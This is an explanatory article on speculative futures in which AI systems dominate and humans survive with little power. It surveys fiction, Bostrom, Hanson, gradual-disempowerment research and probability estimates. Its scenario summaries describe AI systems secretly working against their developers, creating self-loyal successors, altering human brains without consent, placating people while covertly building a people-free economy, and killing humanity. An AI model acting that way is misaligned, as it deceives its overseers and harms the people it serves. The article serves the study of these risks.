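# AI-dominated futures in which humans survive in a degraded state, and how to assess them

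## What these scenarios are and why their assessment is disputed

Researchers and philosophers who write about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) have described outcomes in which humanity survives but is no longer in charge. AI systems and robots do nearly all the work, make nearly all the important decisions, and greatly outnumber people. Humans live on either as a small class of nominal owners or as a large population that has every comfort but no power. People dispute how bad this would be, and even those who expect the same events can disagree about whether the result belongs in the same category as extinction.

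In Case A, the first of two imaginary cases, a trillion automated workers run the economy and ten million humans own all of it on paper. One of these owners holds the title to a shipping network. Each spring her AI adviser drafts the plan for the coming year and explains it to her, and she signs it. The law allows her to refuse, but she has never wanted to, because systems like the adviser taught her as a child, choose what she reads, and formed her idea of what a shipping network is for. She is healthy and would sincerely say that her life is going well. Her position resembles that of the "useless head of state of this giant machine economy" mentioned in Wilbin's podcast interview with the computer scientist David Duvenaud. Duvenaud thinks the change would probably look very good for the average person in the short run.

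In Case B a billion humans live in comfort. AI systems feed, house and entertain them, hold all the power, and have altered them so that they approve of the arrangement.

Some versions are much less comfortable than Cases A and B. The essay *When AIs become consumers* describes a few business owners living in luxury with some human servants, while AIs do both the work and the consuming. The owners no longer need other people even as customers, and everyone else is kept under control until they presumably die out. Cases A and B are harder to judge because nobody in them is obviously suffering.

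### Why this is a separate question from extinction

Unlike extinction, these scenarios leave survivors whose welfare has to be assessed. Those survivors may be rich and may say their lives are very good.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three endpoints in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Extinction means that no living member of the species remains. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive but can never rebuild the capacity for a viable human future. In permanent human disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and has no realistic way of regaining it, though people may remain alive and prosperous. They describe a future by its position on three dimensions: biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency. Case A rates high on survival, extremely high on capacity and close to zero on agency.

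They treat that zero with caution because their agency scale, which runs from 0 to 1, only shows a direction and nobody has calibrated it. The scale also doesn't show how influence is spread among people. A world in which a few thousand humans commanded the machines would be hard to place on it, because humanity would still be in control in some sense even though almost everyone would have no part in that control.

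A little probability shows why it is easy to overlook such futures. Let C be some civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and let E be any of the three endpoints. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The first term covers the disasters people usually have in mind. Gradual disempowerment can fall under the second, because a society could reach Case A without any disaster. A forecaster who counts only disasters would therefore score Case A as a success. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an analyst can drop the second term only by explicitly assuming it is zero.

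### The basic terms

A **degraded state** is one in which humans survive with much less power, ability or independence of mind than people have now. The term leaves open whether such a future is bad overall, because people in it might well be healthier and richer than anyone alive today.

An **automated worker** is an AI system or robot that does a job a human would once have done. The blog essay *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* uses a similar term, "artificial workers", for systems that can do most jobs, including housework, at least as well as a skilled person. Neither term implies that such a system has or lacks experiences.

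**Disempowerment** is the loss of effective human influence over how society develops, whatever formal rights remain. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as effective. People can keep influence over a system without supervising its every action. Airline passengers who cannot fly a plane, for example, are not disempowered, because they can change airlines and vote for different aviation laws. Sienicki and Sienicki judge influence by whether people have the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. The shipping owner formally has that ability, but it is less clear whether she has it in practice, since she has never tried to use it.

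An **existential catastrophe** is extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Philosophers have proposed competing definitions, and the choice between them affects whether each of the two cases counts as an existential catastrophe.

**Value lock-in** is a state in which one set of values governs society and nobody can realistically change it. Lock-in and disempowerment can each occur without the other. A human regime could lock in its own values while staying in charge. Humans could also lose all influence over an economy whose direction keeps shifting with competition, in which case no values would be locked in.

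**Preference change** is a change in what someone wants for its own sake, not in what they believe. Suppose the shipping owner gives up sailing because her adviser has told her that the sea is dangerous. Her belief has changed, and she would sail again if she learned that the sea was safe. If she has instead come to find sailing pointless, her preference has changed, and no fact about the sea would make her want to sail again.

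**Moral status** is the property of mattering morally for one's own sake. Most people think a dog has it and a dishwasher does not. Nobody knows whether automated workers would have it, but the question is hard to set aside because there would be so many of them. Case A has a hundred thousand automated workers for every human. If each counted for only a thousandth as much as a human, together they would still outweigh the humans by a hundred to one.

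### Where the idea comes from

The idea is much older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published a letter in *The Press* titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, under the name Cellarius. He wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people were building their own successors. In time, humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. People would probably be better off, since the machines would depend on them for upkeep and would therefore treat them kindly. Two paragraphs later he demanded "war to the death" against every machine. He added that if people objected that such a war was already impossible, this would only prove that they were "absolutely acquiescent" in their bondage. Butler was joking at least in part, but it is hard to tell how much he meant seriously.

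*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) depicts the comfortable version of this future through a character who lives in it. Vashti lives alone in a small, hexagonal underground room. A worldwide Machine supplies her with air, light, food, music and conversation. She gives and listens to lectures, and is content. By this time no human understands the whole Machine. Every year each attendant knows his own duties better and his neighbour's worse, and progress has "come to mean the progress of the Machine" (*The Machine Stops (8)*, in HiLobrow's serial reprint). Vashti's life "went peacefully forward until the final disaster" (HiLobrow, *The Machine Stops (9)*, 2015).

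In Forster's story, the Machine breaks down, nobody knows how to repair it, and the people who depend on it die. This ending makes the story less useful to an assessor than its fame suggests, because a reader can condemn Vashti's world for the collapse alone, without deciding whether her life was bad while the Machine still worked.

Aldous Huxley closed off that way out in *Brave New World* (1932), where the system works. A world state grows its citizens in bottles, conditions them from infancy to like the work of their caste, and hands out a drug for any remaining unhappiness. The book has no AI, and the rulers are human. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots have orders to serve and obey people and to guard them from harm. They guard people so thoroughly that they forbid anything risky, and they operate on the brains of those who stay unhappy. By the end, the inventor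 who tried to stop them has had the operation and is cheerful. The main character, afraid of the same treatment, insists that he is perfectly happy. This is very nearly Case B, but with the added difficulty that an outside observer could not tell the two men's statements apart. Isaac Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950) is nearer to Case A, since an elected World Co-ordinator holds office while four Machines manage the economies of the Earth's four regions.

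Philosophers began to study the subject in earnest in the early 2000s. Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defined its subject as anything that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or severely limit, for good, what that life could become, so the category covered outcomes in which humans survive. Two years later, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, he asked whether competition might eliminate the kinds of mind and activity that people value. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) classed unrecoverable dystopia with extinction and unrecoverable collapse. By 2025 several papers had described "gradual disempowerment", in which humans lose influence through many small, individually sensible acts of delegation, without machines suddenly seizing power.

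### What people disagree about

Part of the dispute is about facts. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines two of the gradual accounts, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. He objects that in both, every feedback loop pushes towards disaster and nobody puts up meaningful opposition. He thinks this implausible, given how people have treated earlier technologies. He expects mobilisation, counter-mobilisation and perhaps major conflict, some of which might come before the technology does, because people act on what they believe is coming. He compares this to depositors ruining a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail.

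This is a fair complaint about the forecasts, but it concerns whether and how a degraded state would come about, and has little bearing on how to judge one. Jedlička's mechanisms also do not all favour the humans. He lists reactance, the urge to push back when one feels one's freedom shrinking, but he also lists attachment. People who have grown attached to their AI advisers might mobilise on the advisers' side.

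The rest of the dispute would survive perfect foresight. To find out where two people part company, an assessor can put these questions in order:

1. What exactly happens in the scenario? How many humans are there, how many automated workers, who owns things and who decides?
2. What would cause it, and do those causes hold up?
3. Would the automated economy keep humans at all, and how likely is the whole sequence?
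4. Where do the surviving humans' wants come from?
5. Does the outcome meet a stated definition of existential catastrophe?
6. How well do the lives in it go, including those of the automated workers if they have moral status?
7. If the tools have changed what people want, do the old preferences count, or the new ones, or both?
8. Would the state be permanent?

The order matters because later answers depend on earlier ones. An assessor who does not know where people's wants come from cannot tell how much weight to give their reports of happiness. Permanence is part of the definition of existential catastrophe but comes last, so the answer to the fifth question has to be that this would be a catastrophe if it lasted. Permanence also needs its own evidence because, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress, even a long period of very low human influence does not show that people could never recover it.

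Butler returned to the theme of his letter in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he divided its two opinions between two parties. One holds that machines will gradually supersede people until people rank with "the beasts of the field". It calls that future dishonourable and wants to prevent it, but admits that suddenly ending steam power would bring anarchy because so many people depend on it. The other party accepts the forecast. It expects humans to be to the machines what the horse and the dog are to humans, and thinks they will probably be better off as domestic animals under kind masters than in their present wild condition. More information would not settle the disagreement, because the first party is judging that future by the standing people would have and the second by how well they would live.

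The same two parties would disagree about Case A. The first sees an owner who has never made a decision of her own, while the second sees ten million healthy, contented people and no victims. The second can add that the owner herself would say she is happy. The first would reply, much as Butler did in 1863, that her acquiescence is part of the damage.

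## Stating a scenario precisely: the main published versions

The two parties in *Erewhon* at least agreed about the future they were judging. People who argue about AI-dominated futures often have different ones in mind without noticing. "Humans end up as pets" might describe investors living off an economy they do not run, or people whose minds an AI has altered, or creatures that an AI built after the last person died. A description is ready for judgement once it answers six questions:

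1. Who makes the decisions, on paper and in practice?
2. How many humans remain, and what happened to the others?
3. What can the survivors do?
4. What do they want, and why do they want it?
5. Did anyone choose this outcome?
6. Do the AI systems have experiences, so that their lives can go well or badly for them?

In nearly every version, people's position on paper differs from their position in practice, as it does for the shipping owner. The number of survivors means little unless we also know what happened to everyone else. A world of ten million people could follow three centuries of small families or mass death in a single afternoon, and most people's verdict would depend on which it was. A scenario also needs to specify separately what people can do and what they want to do, since someone who could run a shipping network but doesn't care to is in a different position from someone who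 longs to and can't.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an evolutionary future as one that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The test is what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began, had they been able to choose. A compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied still counts as chosen, and so does a market that a government sets up on purpose. Assadi's example of an unchosen change is farming. Early farmers ate worse than hunter-gatherers and had more disease, but their land fed more people, so over thousands of years they took over the hunter-gatherers' territory. Under this definition, an evolutionary future is not necessarily bad and might even be worth choosing.

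Each answer also needs a date, because several of the best-known stories pass through a comfortable stage that doesn't last. A reader who remembers only that stage, or only the ending, will have a different scenario in mind.

### Economies of artificial minds

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two scenarios about minds that run on computers. In one, which he called the mindless outsourcers, these minds outsource more and more of their thinking. A mind that needs arithmetic only when it does its accounts rents the skill from a specialist supplier, then does the same with its other faculties, because the specialists are cheaper and better. Each purchase is sensible, but the result may be only a network of standard parts trading services, with nobody conscious in it. In the other scenario, the minds stay conscious but lose their pleasures. Bostrom suspected that humour,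 art, dancing and much else survive partly because they display health and ability through the time and effort they take. Competitors who could prove their quality with less effort, and who worked in the time they saved, would gradually crowd out those who kept up these activities.

Bostrom returned to both ideas ten years later in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked how workers would feel in an economy of emulations, computer models of particular human brains. In surveys, most living people report being fairly happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. This is little help in predicting how emulations would feel, because their owners could adjust their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. Owners want a return on their investment, so they would choose whatever moods made the workers most productive.

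The workers' state of mind might be joyful eagerness, and since virtual scenery takes few resources to create, they might work in mountaintop palaces. It might also be a sullen or anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom imagined a worker on a steep treadmill whose next break will come in a little over 49 years, when the worker dies. He said nobody knew how likely either version was.

The same passage ends with the unconscious economy. Engineers might build AI from scratch on a design very unlike a brain, or owners might modify emulations step by step until little of the human original remained. Either way, the workforce might have no experiences at all. Bostrom called the extreme case "A Disneyland with no children," a phrase Scott Alexander quoted in an essay that Slate Star Codex Abridged reprints. Alexander had worried that love, family, art and hobbies do not maximise output, and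 he noted that Bostrom went further and worried about consciousness.

Bostrom describes the position of the biological humans in a part of the chapter before the treadmill and Disneyland passages, which contain little about them. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group post, summarises this earlier part. Bostrom assumed that cheap substitutes for human labour would arrive quickly, with little regulation and strong property rights. Human wages would then fall to about the price of the substitute, perhaps below what a person needs to live on. Capital would earn all the income. Humans who owned some would become very rich, and the rest would depend on charity or redistribution. So Bostrom's scenario has a human elite much like the one in Case A, at least at first, but it is easy to miss because the memorable passages are about the workers.

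*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy of emulations, or ems, in far more detail. Hanson, an economist, assumed that ems are cheap to make and then applied standard economics and social science. In his scenario, firms scan perhaps a thousand unusually productive people and copy the scans freely. Competition pushes wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of running the hardware. Short-lived copies do most of the work, often a task of about one subjective hour, and then end or retire. A typical em thinks a thousand times faster than a person, and the economy doubles every few weeks.

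A clan is all the copies of one original. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a clan might have billions or even trillions of members. A thousand clans of a billion members each would make a trillion ems, the same as the number of automated workers in Case A.

In Hanson's scenario, ordinary humans live comfortably on the margins. He explained in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that they must all retire, but that collectively they are rich and quickly get richer. The ems crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". Bryan Caplan, another economist, wrote at Econlib (2016) that these humans have a great life, and that the ems dominate them no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders.

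Caplan's comparison is fair as far as income goes, but "collectively" obscures how that income is distributed. A person who owns nothing when wages collapse does not become rich because the average has risen. The comparison also omits how long the em era would last. Hanson's rough extrapolation from earlier eras gives a total of a year or two, which a typical em would experience as a thousand years or more, while a human would experience it as a year or two of retirement.

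Hanson is firmer than Bostrom on the question of experiences. Ems have the mental habits of the people they copy, and he writes that to most of them it seems good to be an em. But ems are an unusual sample of people, because competition favours those who are conscientious, agreeable and calm, and who don't mind working twelve hours a day. Econlib's reviewer asked why employers would not go further and copy the most "robot-like" people they could find.

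### An economy that serves nobody

Hanson's scenario still has workers who are people of a kind. Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?*, on Slate Star Codex, describes an economy without them. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers have families to support, and its chief executive wants a yacht. The final customer is a mother who drives her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a management program, each time for good commercial reasons. An automated fund takes over the shares. The mother is no longer a customer, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Once every company has changed in this way, the economy can still open mines, build factories and perhaps reach other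 planets, but none of its goods go to people.

The smallest version needs two companies. A manufacturer makes mining robots from steel and sells them to a mining company for steel. The mining company uses the robots to produce steel, which it trades for more robots. The two could keep trading even if nobody else wanted either product.

Alexander then argued against much of his own scenario. The first companies have to sell to humans, and later ones sell to those companies, so all of them should trace back to human demand unless some accidentally form a closed loop. Humans should also remain what he calls "stockholders of last resort", since the first investment was theirs. He could see them dropping out only by accident. For example, if a hundred layers of companies separated people from a mine, and each layer served the next slightly wrongly, the mine's output might have little to do with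 what anyone wanted. If humans do stay in, a gigantic economy would have to serve the same few billion people, and he imagined it fetching them glacier water from Pluto. He didn't expect any of this to happen, because he thought superintelligence would arrive too suddenly for such an economy to develop.

A commenter named Graeme objected that the consumers would not vanish. Even if AI made almost everyone economically obsolete within a couple of years, he wrote, a few million exceptionally wealthy people would still own the first AIs. That is close to Case A. The label "ascended economy" therefore covers both a future in which humans own everything and one in which they no longer have any part in the economy, so anyone who uses it has to say which they mean. Alexander's description of the closed economy as "utterly pointless" also assumes that the algorithms have no experiences that matter.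 If they did, they would benefit from the economy themselves.

### Two stories that end in extinction

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about superhuman AI with two endings. The race ending begins when a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, an AI system that some of its developer's researchers suspect of working against them. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. The successor makes a deal with its Chinese rival, and a joint system called Consensus-1 replaces them both.

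By late 2029 humans know that they are obsolete. Leaders and managers continue in their roles only as a charade, and everyone else collects a luxurious basic income. Most diseases have cures and poverty has ended. People who are still unhappy can post angry messages or enjoy an astonishing new kind of entertainment, and most choose the entertainment. This is plainly a degraded state, and it lasts for some months. In mid-2030 people are in the way of Consensus-1's factories and solar panels, so it releases biological weapons in the major cities. Drones kill the few who survive in bunkers and submarines.

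The story ends in human extinction with a degraded remnant, so it is not an example of human survival. By 2035, ordinary humans have been dead for about five years. Human-like creatures sit in office-like rooms, looking at readouts all day and excitedly approving of everything. They are engineered replacements, and they exist because their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. The story compares their relation to humans with that of corgis to wolves. Because corgis descend from wolves, a common misreading is that an AI keeps tamed humans as pets, but no living person was tamed.

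Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or revival, so a reader who thinks a revived scan would be the same person could call the extinction reversible in principle. In the story, though, nobody is revived, and the scans and genomes are the only remains of the earlier era.

The creatures also differ from the people in Case B, though both look about equally cheerful from outside. Unlike some of those people, the creatures never wanted anything else, so they have no earlier selves who could object.

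*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) collects stories in which all or almost all humans die. In one of them, two AI systems take over the internet and many of the world's robots, and a war between the humans who accept them and the humans who don't kills a large part of humanity. The survivors lead pleasant, entertaining lives, and many fall in love with AI systems whose job is to placate them. On its own, this part of the story could describe Case B, but it is temporary. The ruling AI systems are quietly building a robot economy that needs no people, and the survivors don't notice because they no longer have the power to investigate. The AI systems then harvest them, along with the rest of the living world, for fuel and building material.

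Another story passes through something like Case A. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and only a tiny fraction of humans still matter economically, as owners of robots. Nobody intends to kill anyone, but solar panels are more profitable than crops, so farmland disappears, and within a few years most of the remaining humans have starved or died of other side effects. A reader can condemn either story for the deaths alone, as with Forster's Machine, so judging them doesn't settle what to think of a Case A or Case B in which humans stay comfortable.

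### The comparison with domestic animals

Butler's comparison of humans to horses and dogs recurs in this literature, but not always with the same meaning. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, an opinion piece from around 2023, compares the likely future to the way humans turned wolves into loyal companions. In its scenario, people come to rely on AI for tutoring, medicine and transport until so many depend on it and defend it that no one can remove it, much as with urban freeways. The law-abiding majority ride in robotaxis and private aircraft, while felons, dissidents and their families are put on no-fly, no-ride and no-bank lists. Several AI personas compete for human followers, who could equally be called partners or subjects.

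In the breeder's sense, domestication means inherited change over many generations, as when wolves became dogs. None of this fits that definition, since the people in the Mercatus piece keep their heredity but become dependent. Anyone who calls humans domesticated should therefore say whether the AI systems would satisfy people's existing wants or change them. If they would change them, it also matters whether they do so through upbringing, as in Case A, or by altering the people themselves, as in Case B.

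### The versions side by side

The table applies the six questions to each version. *AI 2027* has two rows because its answers change completely between 2029 and 2035.

| Scenario | Who decides | Humans left | What they can do | What they want, and why | Who chose it | Do the AI systems have experiences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Future of Human Evolution* | Competing digital minds | Hardly discussed | Hardly discussed | Hardly discussed | Nobody | Perhaps not (outsourcers); yes (joyless workers) |
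| Bostrom, unconscious economy | Owners of capital, at least at first | Rich owners and their dependants at first; possibly nobody later | Live on capital or charity | Not stated | Nobody | No |
| Hanson | Ems, through clans, firms and cities | The existing population, retired | Live on investments; cannot earn wages | Much the same as now | Nobody | Yes |
| Slate Star Codex | Automated companies | A few billion, or none who matter economically | Hold shares and consume | Ordinary wants; no cause given | Nobody | Not stated; the argument assumes not |
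| *AI 2027*, late 2029 | Consensus-1, behind human figureheads | Nearly everyone | Collect an income or pretend to work | Comfort and entertainment, which AI supplies | The AI systems; humans approved many of the steps | Not stated |
| *AI 2027*, 2035 | Consensus-1 | None; engineered creatures instead | The creatures watch readouts | The creatures approve of everything, by design | The AI systems | Not stated |
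| Critch and Tsimerman, before the extermination | Two AI systems | The survivors of a world war | Enjoy themselves; cannot investigate | Pleasure and AI partners, which keep them quiet | The AI systems and their human allies | Not stated |
| Mercatus Center | AI systems with human partners | Nearly everyone | Use AI services, if they comply | Convenience, through habit and dependence | Nobody | Not stated |

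The column on wants is the weakest. Most of these versions describe what the humans receive and leave the reader to assume that they want it for the usual reasons. Only the 2035 creatures have wants with a fully specified origin, and they aren't people. Many of the entries on experiences are also blank.

### Case A and Case B in full

Case A and Case B are illustrations made for this text, with those answers stipulated. Their numbers are round figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not forecasts.

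In Case A there are a trillion automated workers and ten million humans. The human population fell from eight billion because families became smaller, not because people were killed. Eventually each generation was half the size of the one before. Ten such halvings would leave a little under eight million people, so the decline could happen in about three centuries. People who owned nothing lived on payments from owners until their own family lines died out.

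The remaining humans own every company, mine and machine. Like the shipping owner, they run them by signing plans they could legally refuse. Nobody knows what would happen if many owners refused at once, because it has never happened. The owners are healthy, long-lived and well educated by present standards, but none of them could run a power station or a shipping network without AI help.

They are content, and their wants grew out of their AI-guided upbringing. No one has operated on their brains, and the AI systems do not lie to them. An owner who asks how much power she has gets a truthful answer and finds it uninteresting. Nobody planned this world. It came about because companies that followed AI advice outgrew companies that didn't. Almost no one alive at the start would have chosen it, so it is an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense.

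In Case B there are a billion humans, about an eighth of the present population, and the decline again comes through small families. AI systems hold all the power, in law as well as in fact. The humans live in comfort and can fall in love, raise children, play music and walk in the mountains, but they own nothing important, have no vote or veto, and have no say in production, law or what happens to humanity next.

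At first many humans resented their condition. The AI systems then altered people's brains, without asking, so that they would approve of it for its own sake. The change is heritable, so although some of the oldest people remember objecting, the young have always approved. The alteration left people's beliefs accurate, so they know what the AI systems did to them, and they approve of that too. The AI systems chose this outcome, not humans. The case assumes that the AI systems keep humans around and does not explain why.

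Both cases leave open whether the arrangement could ever be undone and whether the AI systems have experiences. Each case therefore has two versions, one in which the AI workforce feels something and one in which it feels nothing. The other details are fixed, but an assessor can vary them. Someone who objects to Case B but not Case A can change one detail at a time, for instance by giving the people in Case B their property back or by supposing that the owners in Case A also had the operation, and see which change alters their judgment.

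## Checking the causes: automation, competition and loss of influence

In Case A, humanity lost control of its economy because companies that followed AI advice outgrew companies that didn't. A reader may well doubt that this alone could cause such a loss without a war, a coup or even a decision.

The fullest account of the missing steps comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It has no villain. The AI systems need not scheme against anyone, and each may do exactly what its owner asks. The argument consists of six claims:

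1. Large social systems, such as the economy and the state, broadly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
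4. Some of these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may be better than people at collecting such rewards.
5. Drift in one system makes drift in the others worse, since money buys political influence and political influence brings in money.
6. If the systems all drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

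Most of the argument depends on the influence people have without trying. For example, a government that draws its soldiers from the population cannot treat the soldiers' families too badly, whatever its constitution allows. Every known society has had this kind of restraint, so it is easy to assume that the constitution alone keeps a government from mistreating people.

### How the economy, culture and the state could stop depending on people

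Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for work has been about 60% of GDP for over a century. The figures overlap because people mostly spend what they earn. A person in a rich country can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for wages, and because she earns wages herself. Earlier machines left this exchange intact. Calculators took over arithmetic, but somebody still had to decide what was worth calculating. If an AI system does both jobs, the worker has no work left to sell, and when her wages stop she loses most of her say over what the economy produces.

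Firms would have ordinary reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power and run it all night, and they face few of the taxes and safety rules that come with an employee. A manager who checks the system's decisions slows it down, which puts the firm at a disadvantage if a competitor skips the checks. People would also react in advance. A student who expects machines to translate better than she can by the time she graduates will study something else, which leaves fewer translators and gives firms another reason to use machines.

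Wage figures might give little warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

They distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy. Some goods might still be very cheap, so a person could have endless entertainment but be unable to afford food. Case A is relative disempowerment in which people keep legal ownership.

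Culture, including beliefs and habits as well as films and songs, has so far needed people to carry it. Some of it spreads because it is useful, like a recipe, and some because it exploits a weakness. A belief that ruins the people who hold it has usually died out with their community, which limited the damage. If AI systems came to create ideas and pass them on, an idea could ruin people and still keep spreading.

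Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and that text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, and people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating. The case therefore shows only that a pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily.

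Human culture might even do well while losing influence. They compare this with the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

States have needed people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues think this need did much to make states responsive. They think the need for public education, for instance, was a substantial reason why South Korea and Taiwan went from autocracy to democracy within two generations. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose one reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Automated police would not refuse an order, as human police sometimes do. Elections could continue, but the winners would ask AI systems what laws to propose, how to draft them and what the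 existing law means, which would put them in much the same position as the shipping owner.

The evidence for this comes partly from states that live on oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. That comparison is suggestive but not decisive. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, so institutions that are strong before the money arrives may survive it. However, Norway still needed its citizens to work as police and civil servants, whereas a state that could use AI for those jobs might not.

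### Why one system might not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may fail to check each other. Governments regulate companies and voters hold governments to account, but influence can also run the other way through the same connections. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. They also argue that the pressure to adopt AI would act on every system at once, leaving no part of society unaffected and able to correct the others.

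Fixing a loss of influence in one area can also cause one in another. Suppose a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can afford to buy things again, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their work or taxes. If the state also protects them from harmful AI-made culture, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more control over the state would help with that, but it would also give more control to whoever shapes their opinions.

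This shows that dependence would grow, but not that anyone would abuse it. Retired people today produce little and depend heavily on the state, yet governments court them because they vote. Their votes matter because human officials count them and human soldiers accept the result, so we can't infer from their example whether elections would bind a government with an automated army.

Kulveit and colleagues list remedies, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. Each one gives up some of the value AI could produce, and the more it gives up, the more a company gains by getting around it. A country that keeps its limits may also fall behind one that drops them, and the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least influence.

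### What could stop competition from deciding

That last point, the subject of Assadi's paper, is about competition in general more than about AI. His historical example is the spread of farming, which the writer Jared Diamond called "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. Stone Age people couldn't coordinate across the world, so a band that disliked farming could only move away, die out or take it up.

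This can seem remote today because countries survive inefficient policies. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom might not last. First, people can tolerate some inefficiency because they live far above subsistence, but incomes can't grow forever, and population might then catch up. Second, technology has been changing too fast for competition to eliminate less competitive practices, since the practices that win in one century are out of date in the next. If technological change slowed, competition would have time to eliminate them.

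Competition could then lock in the outcome in two ways. It could reach a stable equilibrium, in which the same practices keep winning because no new technology disrupts them. It could also change what the competitors value. For example, if digital minds worked harder when they loved their work, employers would copy the keenest ones, and after many rounds hardly any mind would care about anything but work. Somebody might then end the competition and ask everyone what future they want, but the competition would already have shaped their answers. A referendum in Case A would have the same problem.

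Allan Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for the permanent loss of humanity's potential through competitive pressure. Competition tends to remove good things that don't help anyone win. What succeeds in competition does overlap with what is good, or the modern world would contain far less that is good, but there is no reason to expect the two to match exactly. How much would have to be lost before the result counted as an existential catastrophe depends on how "existential catastrophe" is defined.

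Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- **A world government** could forbid practices that pay but that nobody wants. None has ever existed. One might grow out of international institutions, or one country might conquer the rest after a burst of growth. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might take a country that starts at 15% to something like 95%. The government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, it would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time for which the Earth can still support life.
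- **Strong multilateral coordination** could do the same work without a single ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot along each day. They policed the system themselves. States managed something comparable when they limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
- **A strong defensive advantage** would let a group ignore its competitors without being overrun. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because, until ships improved, no farmers could reach them. In tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe may isolate groups of galaxies from one another in much the same way.

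AI negotiators might find bargains that people miss, and AI systems that don't age could enforce an agreement for a very long time. But agreements have to be verified, and technology can also make cheating harder to detect. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write innocent-looking software that would secretly cheat in an imaginary nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

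The remedies are not safe either. A world government could become a tyranny with no outside world to compare it with or borrow ideas from. Assadi adds that people who worry about value erosion usually think competition shapes history more than decisions do, so they should also doubt that their own decisions will prevent that erosion.

### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi turns the three conditions into an inequality:

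P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He does not put numbers in it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an assessor gives a 70% chance of no lasting world government. If there is none, she thinks it 60% likely that strong coordination will be missing too, and if both are missing, 50% likely that defence will have no strong advantage. Then

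0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21.

This figure applies only if humanity gets that far. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first, she multiplies the figure by 0.9 and gets about 0.19.

The result is a minimum because having one of the conditions may not be enough to prevent an evolutionary future. A world government, for example, could exist and never use its power to restrain competition. But this minimum depends on the assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent. An assessor who thinks it only 80% likely in that situation should multiply by 0.8, which lowers the minimum from 0.19 to about 0.15.

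The inequality is most useful for showing what it takes to dismiss the possibility. Someone who is 95% sure of an effective world government can replace 0.7 with 0.05, which lowers the product before the adjustment to 0.015. The figure stays too large to ignore unless someone is very confident that at least one of the conditions won't hold.

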